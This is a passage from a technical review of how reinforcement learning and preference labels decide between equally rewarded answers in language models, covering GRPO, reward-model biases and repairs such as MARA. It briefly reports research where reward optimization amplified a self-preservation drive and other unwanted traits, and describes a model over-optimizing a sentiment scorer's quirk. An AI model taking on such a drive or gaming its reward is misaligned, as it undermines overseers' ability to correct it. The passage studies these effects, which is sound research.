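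Rad and colleagues also note in a footnote that the drift depends on the update rule. Natural-gradient methods rescale each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, which removes the extra factor of $p_i$. Two tied answers then keep the same ratio, apart from random variation in which answers the model samples. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus also changes the outcome, because the algorithm then optimizes a different objective, whose maximum lies at a fixed ratio of A to B. The rich-get-richer effect therefore occurs with plain gradient ascent on separate softmax parameters, but other algorithms can avoid it without using any information about A and B.

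In one demonstration, Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid to either of two destinations worth the same reward. Thirty-five routes led to one and seven to the other. Trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both destinations early on, but later went to the one with more routes nearly every time. In this case, the extra routes broke the tie because they led the agent to that destination more often, so training reinforced going there more often.

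### When the model cannot represent the ideal solution

The closed-form solution assumes that the network can represent any distribution over answers. Dymetman argues that because real networks have limited capacity, collapse is likely even with a KL penalty. A language model can give the same right answer every time by learning just one token for each step. Giving all right answers in their original proportions is harder, because the model has to coordinate its choices wherever the text could branch, so that each opening leads to a suitable ending. For some simple checking programs, no model that writes one token at a time can reproduce those proportions exactly.

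If the algorithm cannot reach the ideal policy, the best it can do is reach the best available one, which is the most accurate one when $\beta$ is small. The most accurate policies it can reach tend to repeat a few safe answers, so Dymetman expects training to move toward them. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

His toy experiment illustrates the conflict using answers that are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. An answer is right if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are right, and the starting model produces one of them about 35 percent of the time. The trained model chooses its third symbol based only on the second, so it cannot check whether the third matches the first.

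With $\beta = 0.2$, 97 percent of the trained model's answers were 000, 111 or 222, the right answers that it could produce by copying the previous symbol. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gave 000 alone 97 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.01$, 99.6 percent. It almost never gave the six right answers besides 000, 111 and 222, though they make up about 49 percent of the filtered model's output. Here training favored the answers that the network could most easily represent, which need not be the ones the reference model preferred.

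The handicapped model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model's proportions, as Dymetman shows by fitting it to them directly. But one of the policies he obtained that way was right only about 39 percent of the time. Within this model family, there is a tradeoff between variety and accuracy, and a developer who wanted correct answers might accept the collapse. The experiment also uses a tiny model under a drastic restriction, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how strong the effect is in a network with billions of parameters.

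When Dymetman let the third symbol depend on both earlier ones, the model had enough capacity to represent the filtered distribution perfectly, but gradient ascent with a very small $\beta$ still collapsed. Steep early gains in accuracy moved the model toward a single answer before it could get near that distribution. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. A developer therefore cannot predict from the objective alone how a tie will be broken, even when the objective has a unique solution that the network can represent.

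### How GRPO handles ties

A GRPO group whose answers are all right produces no update, which fits the drift formula, in which A gains on B only while wrong answers still occur. Suppose a group of four contains A twice, B once and a wrong answer, C, once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and C gets about −1.73. Each copy of A has the same advantage as the copy of B, so A gets twice as much total weight in the update because it appears twice.

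Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes this drift last longer. In large groups that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p_C(1 - p_C)}$, so the gap between A and B grows at a rate of $(p_A - p_B)\sqrt{p_C/(1 - p_C)}$. At the start of the example this rate is about 0.16, twice the rate without the division. Once plain gradient ascent has reduced C to 1 percent, it would be about 0.08, ten times the plain rate. The division is meant to keep prompts with small reward differences from having little effect on training, but as a side effect it prolongs the drift between answers with equal rewards.

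When a reward model scores the answers instead of a checking program, exact ties are rare but near-ties are common. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small differences between scores. For example, scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.699 and 0.700 for four equally good answers give advantages of about +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same as rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5.

Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the 1.41 in the near-tied group only to about 1.24. The harm from amplifying such small differences depends on the kind of error. If the reward model's errors are random, they will favor different answers in different groups and largely cancel out. If it has a slight but consistent bias toward, say, a reassuring tone, GRPO will turn that bias into a full-strength signal in every group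 where nothing else separates the answers. Such a bias may come from the raters, for instance through their preference for typical text.

### Training on random rewards

The most extreme tie arises when the reward is random, since every behavior then earns the same on average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Training with random rewards also raised the share of answers in which the model wrote code as part of its reasoning from about 65 percent to more than 90 percent, although it could not run the code.

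Random rewards contain no information about code, so the researchers looked for a cause in the algorithm. GRPO normally clips its updates, which means it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen more than a set proportion (often a fifth) above its value when the answer was sampled. With a limit of one fifth, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never affects that token. This asymmetry can favor what the model already tends to do, even if rewards are good as often as they are bad. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

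Spurious rewards that helped Qwen models often did not help Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. This would be expected if training amplified an existing habit. In Qwen2.5-Math, writing code was correlated with correct answers, while other model families either lacked the habit or did not benefit from it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later argued that training on random rewards could have raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by helping it recall test problems, many of which were probably in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in that data, only accurate rewards brought consistent improvement. This objection applies more to the gain in accuracy than to the change in the model's habits.

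The theory in *Rate or Fate?* also gives little reason to expect a general effect. Rad and colleagues describe a checker by the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A random reward makes this difference zero, and their equations then predict no systematic change, only fluctuation from sampling. They trained a Qwen-2.5-3B model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. However, their equations assume steps so small that clipping hardly matters, and clipping is the mechanism that Shao and colleagues proposed. Clipping therefore remains a plausible tie-breaker when training uses larger steps, though the evidence for it comes mainly from one model family.

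### Evidence from language models

Researchers have repeatedly found that reinforcement learning makes language models' outputs less varied. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model often becomes more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The decline over many attempts suggests that the model has lost some of the solutions it used to find.

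Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied this narrowing by grouping chains of reasoning into strategies. They counted two chains as the same strategy if training updates tend to strengthen or weaken them together. In their experiments, Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO or one of four related recipes came to concentrate on a single strategy, and their accuracy on a recent mathematics competition then dropped abruptly. This happened even with the two recipes that included a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

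Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why such penalties fail, but it applies only when the best strategy earns more than the next best by a sufficient margin relative to the penalty. Exactly tied strategies have no such margin, and under the closed-form solution, a KL penalty would preserve the ratio of their probabilities. Huang and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence about strategies that differ somewhat in success rate than about true ties.

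Most of the evidence on how algorithms break ties concerns diversity rather than values. The experiments count distinct proofs, grid positions or reasoning strategies. None of those described here tests whether a model rewarded equally for candid and tactful answers comes to favor candor in unrelated situations. The equations apply to such answers too, since they involve only rewards and probabilities. They predict which of the tied answers a model will give more often on its training prompts, but not how it will behave in other situations.

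### Two repairs

Both of the main proposals for preserving tied answers alter the rewards and leave the rest of the algorithm nearly unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the closed-form solution, which shows how much extra reward a rarer answer needs to become as likely as a commoner one. For B to match A, its reward must be higher by $\beta \log (0.4/0.2)$, or about 0.07 when $\beta = 0.1$. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), pays exactly this supplement. It first picks a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good, and an anchor $z$, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. It then replaces the reward $R(y)$ with

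$$\bar R(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau \\ R(z) + \beta \big( \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \big) & \text{if } R(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, B gets 1.07 and C stays at 0. The ideal policy then produces A and B equally often. The change takes two lines of pseudocode. According to the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the change made the outputs of language models and a molecule-design model more diverse without lowering their quality.

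The formula replaces a good answer's own reward with the anchor's. MARA therefore also ignores small reward differences between good answers, which helps if those differences are errors and hurts if they are not. An answer that scores 0.01 below the threshold gets no supplement, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal when a reward model supplies the scores.

Sinha and colleagues instead remove the factor that makes common answers grow faster. Their inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. In GRPO, they estimate this probability by the outcome's share of the group, $\hat p(o)$, and set a floor $\epsilon$ to prevent enormous rewards for rare outcomes:

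$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \epsilon)}$$

In the group with two copies of A, one of B and one of C, the scaled rewards are 2 for each A, 4 for B and 0 for C. The average is 2, so A's advantage is zero, B's is positive and C's is negative. Over time the model's probabilities become proportional to the original rewards, which in this example means 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C. When rewards are not all 0 or 1, the same rule leaves mediocre answers with a sizable share, since an answer with a reward of 0.5 would appear half as often as one with a reward of 1.

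Sinha and colleagues tested the method with the language model Gemma-3 4B on puzzles that have several valid solutions, such as finding every causal graph that fits a set of observations. The fraction of valid solutions that the trained model could produce rose from 16 percent with ordinary GRPO to 44 percent on causal graphs, from 32 to 90 percent on three-dimensional block structures, and from 9.5 to 61 percent on logical expressions. In a drug-design task, the number of distinct molecules above a demanding score rose from 418 with an established method to 1,580.

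The gains varied with the settings. On the causal graphs, with the floor at 0.2, the model recovered 18 percent of solutions with groups of four answers, 44 percent with groups of sixteen and 26 percent with groups of thirty-two. The method also requires outcomes that repeat, so that the algorithm can count them. Long pieces of advice almost never repeat exactly, as causal graphs can, so a developer applying the method to advice would first have to decide which differences in wording, tone or moral emphasis make two answers count as different outcomes.

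Both repairs aim to produce variety, but a developer doesn't always want an even split between equally rewarded answers. A model that gives the thrifty advice half the time and the fair-minded advice the other half may suit some users. But if the model admits uncertainty in A and hides it in B, and the checking program accepts both, the developer would want A every time, and neither repair would ensure that.

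## What preference labels teach when two answers are equally good

When people rather than a checking program judge the answers, a rater often breaks the tie before the training algorithm can, by marking one of two equally good answers as better. The reward model learns from these labels, so any habit that influences the rater's choices can become part of the reward.

### Forced choices

If a rating scale has no middle option, a rater who finds two answers equally good must still pick one, and the resulting "chosen" and "rejected" labels look the same as those from a strong preference. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), few human preference datasets allow a label for indifference, because it seems to carry no useful information about the two answers.

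An arbitrary pick between two equally good answers still affects training. If the chosen answer's score leads by $\Delta$, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. That strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen answer already leads by three points, so a pick between answers with equal scores pushes about ten times as hard as a label the reward model already fits by that margin. Since the answers don't differ in quality, the reward model can fit the label only by giving weight to some other difference between them, such as length or a friendlier opening.

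Whether that weight lasts depends on how raters pick. Suppose that in many tied pairs one answer contains a list and the other doesn't. If raters pick at random, lists win about half the time and the best-fitting weight for a list is close to zero. If raters pick the list 55 percent of the time, the best-fitting weight is $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ points, and collecting more labels will not remove it, because more labels reduce only the random error. That error is about $2/\sqrt{N}$ points for $N$ pairs, or 0.2 for 100 pairs and 0.02 for 10,000. A feature that appears in few pairs can therefore gain a noticeable weight by chance, but a common feature is unlikely to gain one unless raters share a habit of picking it.

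With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.20 multiplies the odds that an answer contains a list by about seven, if training reaches the optimum.

Rating instructions sometimes include an explicit tie-breaker. In an audit described in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose "Tie", but they could also consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting if the answers were otherwise tied. A rater who always considers all four will seldom choose "Tie", because two answers are rarely alike in all of them.

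### How often raters tie or disagree

Raters often declare a tie when they are allowed to. On arena websites, users put a question to two anonymous models and either pick a winner or call a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 comparisons across three arena datasets, and draws made up 30 to 40 percent of each dataset. Draws were over a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones. Both models probably answer such questions correctly, so a rater who couldn't call a draw would have little besides style to judge by.

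Raters also often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. After the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters favored different answers in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Most disagreements came from taste or unclear requests. In hand-categorized samples, the level of detail contributed to 38 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

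Hiring experts does not eliminate disagreement. Two of the four people who rated each MultiPref pair were screened experts, and Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that these two gave different labels half the time. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other, the two groups preferred opposite answers 9.2 percent of the time. If a developer recruits from only one group, that choice will therefore decide some ties and some real disputes.

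Part of the variation is random even within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68 percent of the time. The researchers used only the "much better" labels to test models because they found the "slightly better" ones too inconsistent. The sample is small, but it suggests that many mild preferences are close to random, in which case they would largely average out in a big dataset.

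Reward models strongly favor one answer in many pairs that human raters consider tied. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref and measured how strongly it favored the answer it scored higher. On pairs with a clear human preference, the scores implied that a rater would pick that answer 79 percent of the time on average. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figure was 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for an indifferent model. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, the figures were 84 percent on clear preferences and 76 percent on ties. The measure cannot fall below 50 percent, so both random scoring errors and shared habits raise it.

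### Typicality bias

The best-measured shared habit is typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, expected to find it because psychologists have long known that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what is easy to read. As a measure of how typical an answer is, they used the probability that a base model gives it. They then wrote the reward as

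$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality, and $\epsilon(x)$ is an error that is the same for all answers to a prompt.

The estimate of $\alpha$ used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The analysis took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

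Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, and a preference for it would appear in the regression as typicality bias. In four further datasets, base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 percent of pairs. Those comparisons don't hold correctness constant, and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one dataset, so they are weaker evidence about human raters.

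The effect on a trained model follows from the closed-form solution, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The typicality term contributes $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

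Training now raises the reference model's odds between equally good answers to the power $\gamma$ instead of preserving them. If $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then $\gamma = 6.7$, so when the reference model gives one answer twice as often as another, the trained model gives it about 100 times as often ($2^{6.7}$).

That figure is only an illustration, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If one 100-token answer is twice as probable as another, their log-probabilities differ by 0.69 in total but by only 0.0069 per token. At 0.57 points per unit, the more probable answer gains about 0.004 points of reward, and the odds rise from 2:1 to about 2.08:1. The value of $\beta$ is also hard to interpret without knowing the range of the reward model's scores. Still, any positive $\alpha$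 makes $\gamma$ greater than 1 and sharpens the reference model's existing preferences.

In one example of this collapse from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked to name a US state answered "California" 95 percent of the time and "Texas" in nearly all other cases. Such models retained the alternatives. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, its probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. Raters who prefer typical answers could have caused the collapse, but so could the drift toward common answers under plain gradient ascent, and the example can't distinguish between the two.

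### Length, format and position

In other experiments, researchers built the ties themselves. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a formatting feature from answers to make pairs that differed only in that feature. An unbiased scorer would favor the formatted version 50 percent of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, and three reward models favored it, on 200 pairs per feature.

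| Scorer | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

All four favor bold text, but some favor emojis while others favor answers without them. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several known biases. The retraining did not target formatting, and the preference for lists grew from 68.5 percent in FsfairX to 84 percent in OffsetBias.

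Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every example containing a list from a set of 71,600 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest favored lists 51 percent of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the chosen answer had a list, or 0.14 percent of the data, raised this to 71.5 percent, and adding 0.7 percent raised it to 77.5 percent. So few pairs could have such a large effect because no other example gave the reward model any evidence about lists. If the dataset had still contained other lists, many other pairs would also have affected how the model scored them.

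Human raters share some of these preferences. In arena data, the answers that users preferred averaged 192 words and the others 160, and lists appeared in 39 percent of the preferred answers and 32 percent of the rest. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so length bias may not explain the whole difference in length. Reward models often show these preferences more strongly than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models' preference rates differed from human ones by more than 50 percent for vague or jargon-filled answers, but by only about 15 percent for structured ones. These biases have persisted despite several attempts to fix them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that five strong reward models still had biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with a new one toward the styles of particular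 language models.

Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs in both orders, and swapping the answers reversed the verdict on 24 to 45 percent of items. But a reward model that scores each answer separately cannot learn to favor the second position the way it can learn to favor length or format, because the order is not part of its input. Position bias therefore adds noise to its training data, provided developers randomize the order. If answers from one source usually come second, the model will learn to favor their style. MultiPref's labels favor the second answer by 1.78 to 1, though Jha does not establish whether position or quality is responsible.

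The "Ties" portion of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts like the one about rainbow colors. Malik and colleagues check whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Leading models' combined scores ranged from about 67 to 91 out of 100. A reward model can pass and still strongly prefer one correct answer over another. One that gave "red" 5 points, "green" 3 and "brown" 0 would pass, yet with $\beta = 0.1$ the two-point difference would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by nearly 500 million. The test may also contain a superficial cue, since *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for such patterns, found this portion sensitive to length, with an odds ratio of 2.0.

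### Finding unintended features in a reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to list such features systematically. The researchers distinguished target features, which developers want a reward model to learn, from spoiler features, which it learns by accident. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, about 160,800 pairs, for two target features and 17 spoilers. They then used a regression to estimate how many points of reward each feature added when the others stayed the same, which they called its feature imprint.

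They applied this to an open reward model before and after its training on the dataset. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, as intended. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive, so an eloquent answer still earned extra reward with helpfulness and harmlessness held constant. After training, the reward model scored the rejected text higher in 26 percent of pairs.

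Many of the pairs offered little to learn from, since GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness did not distinguish the two texts in 73 percent of them. That count of ties is generous, because the marks were yes or no and a person might prefer the more helpful of two helpful answers. In a further test, another model rewrote 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 percent, and the only significant cause was a change in how positive the texts sounded. When the chosen text became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose modestly, by 13 percent.

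*SEAL* can find only features that someone has already listed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates candidate explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them on altered answers. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and the use of numbers to express uncertainty.

### Traits that accompany better answers

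A trait can gain reward even if raters never use it to break a tie. If the better answers in a dataset usually share some irrelevant trait, "reward quality" and "reward quality and the trait" fit the labels almost equally well. This can happen even when the raters don't care about the trait or dislike it.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, each about half the time. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best and worst answers to each prompt.

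In 41.21 percent of the pairs GPT-4.1 labeled, only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05 against 1.31 percent. When two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. The reward model trained on its labels nevertheless scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9 percent of new pairs with similar content.

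The researchers next optimized against this reward with DPO, with proximal policy optimization (PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm), and by keeping the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers. They varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality, and also trained two "clean" models that had never learned to connect the two.

| Model and method | Answers with "AI" before | After |
|---|---|---|
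| Strong link to quality, PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Strong link, best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Weak link, best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Clean Qwen3-4B, PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Clean Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

When answers with and without the word were about equally good, selection did not make the word more common. But best-of-16 selection amplified nine other traits that the researchers linked to quality, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a drive for self-preservation.

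The labels account for only part of the rise to 100 percent. The researchers had built a model whose good answers nearly always contained the word, so any pressure toward quality also favored the word. Even selection with four outside reward models that scored "AI" lower made it more common. The clean models isolate the effect of the labels better, and their increases were 11 and 4 percentage points. Still, it took few pairs in which only the chosen answer had the trait to bias a reward model. When such pairs made up 5 percent of an ordinary dataset, best-of-16 selection amplified the trait about as much as with the full tampered dataset.

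Three reward models designed to resist spurious features did not solve the problem. Two of them limited the word to 59 and 67 percent of answers under PPO, but answer quality also improved less. Despite the name "alignment tampering", a model could produce this result without intending it. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a damaging link between quality and an unwanted trait arises in ordinary training.

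### The wedding parties

A well-known story about unintended preferences concerns a language model that eventually wrote about a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The earliest source appears to be *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 online post by the pseudonymous writer janus, who heard the story from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and introduces it with the words "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The resulting model usually moved the story smoothly to a wedding party, but at least once it inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about one.

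The case illustrates how strong optimization can turn a scorer's quirk into a nearly universal habit. A reader might find a wedding, a reunion and a recovery from illness equally happy. A crude sentiment scorer may rate the three almost the same but score weddings slightly higher, and with enough training that small difference will lead the model to choose weddings almost every time.

The wedding story is poor evidence for anything more specific. The reward came from a sentiment scorer, so the story doesn't show how human raters choose between equally good answers. If weddings scored clearly higher than other happy scenes, the model was maximizing a badly chosen reward, and no tie was involved. The post gives no scores for either, so we can't tell from it how close they were. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

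## How the base model shapes a reward model's values

Developers make a reward model by copying a language model and training the copy on raters' preferences. The language model has already learned from a huge body of text which words and ideas go together. When no rater has compared two answers, such as "freedom" and "love", much of the difference between their scores can come from that earlier learning.

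A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose developers freeze the copied network and train only the added output layer, starting from zero. The frozen network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, called a representation, and the output layer computes the score $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, each labeled pair pushes the weights $w$ in the direction $h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)$, the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected answers. After training, the gap between two answers $A$ and $B$ to a new prompt $x'$ is

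$$r(x',A) - r(x',B) = \sum_i a_i\, \big[h(x_i,y_{c,i}) - h(x_i,y_{r,i})\big] \cdot \big[h(x',A) - h(x',B)\big]$$

where $a_i$ is a positive number that measures how much pair $i$ has moved the weights. Raters determine which answer in each pair counts as chosen, but every $h$ comes from the copied network. Suppose raters choose a comforting reply over a brisk one, $A$ is "love" and $B$ is "freedom". If the product of the two brackets is 0.5 in one network and −0.2 in another, the same label raises "love" in the first and "freedom" in the second.

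In practice, training usually changes the inner layers too, so the representations shift, and with enough data the starting point may have less influence. In papers on reward models, "base model" means that starting point, even when developers have already fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

### Scoring every token

In 2025, Christian and colleagues used exhaustive token search, which scores every possible single-token answer to a question. This shows what a reward model favors without anyone having to guess in advance. Each question takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. Two-token answers would require billions, so the search doesn't cover them, but it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single tokens.

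The Gemma-based model that ranked "LOVE" first gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect that these words appeared disproportionately often in rejected answers. If so, this bias came from the preference data rather than the base model.

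Across the ten reward models, base model alone accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. This figure is hard to interpret because the models also differed in other ways. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the six Llama-based models had 3 or 8 billion. When the regression also included size, developer and position on a leaderboard of reward models, only leaderboard position remained clearly significant. A stepwise regression kept base model as a second factor, but with a much smaller coefficient than leaderboard position (0.05 compared with 0.69).

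Common words also tended to score higher. All ten models showed this pattern for the question about the "best" thing ever, but only two did once the researchers corrected for positive words being more common in English. After the same correction, eight models showed it for the "worst" thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that word frequencies learned in pretraining affect the reward, though raters' typicality bias could have a similar effect.

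### Agency and communion

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues measured the contrast between "freedom" and "love" using two categories from psychology. Agency concerns individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "skills", while communion concerns relationships and includes words such as "friends" and "love". The researchers took nouns from a dictionary that experts had compiled for these categories and had the same ten reward models score them as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst.

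For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The scores therefore depended on whether the prompt asked for something good or bad. If the models had simply given certain words high scores, they would have ranked those words high for both kinds of prompt.

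The difference between the families was moderate, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups followed a bell curve, a value of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group exceeded one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

The Llama-based models favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

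Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a dictionary of moral terms. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness relatively high, while Gemma-based models did so for words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the result for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher for both kinds of prompt. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly than a moral judgment.

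### The same split in the language models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same difference as the reward models, including the reversal for negative prompts. The versions that had undergone only pretraining did too, so the difference cannot have originated in instruction tuning or preference labels.

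The researchers also compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary, without choosing words in advance. If the second model is treated as a fine-tuned version of the first, the closed-form solution for KL-penalized training gives the reward that would have produced it. Up to a constant and a scale factor, that reward is $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a token.

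Used directly, this formula exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-6}$ in the other has a log-ratio of 13.8, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.8. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the token's average probability:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

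The first token now scores about 0.000007 and the second about 0.63. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The measure recovered those words.

When they applied it to the move from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The 21 results are not independent, since they reuse seven Llama models and three Gemma models, and models in the same family share much of their development. Still, they make it unlikely that the original contrast was a chance feature of two small models.

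### How much preference data it takes

Existing reward models differ in size, data and training method, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. The rest used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

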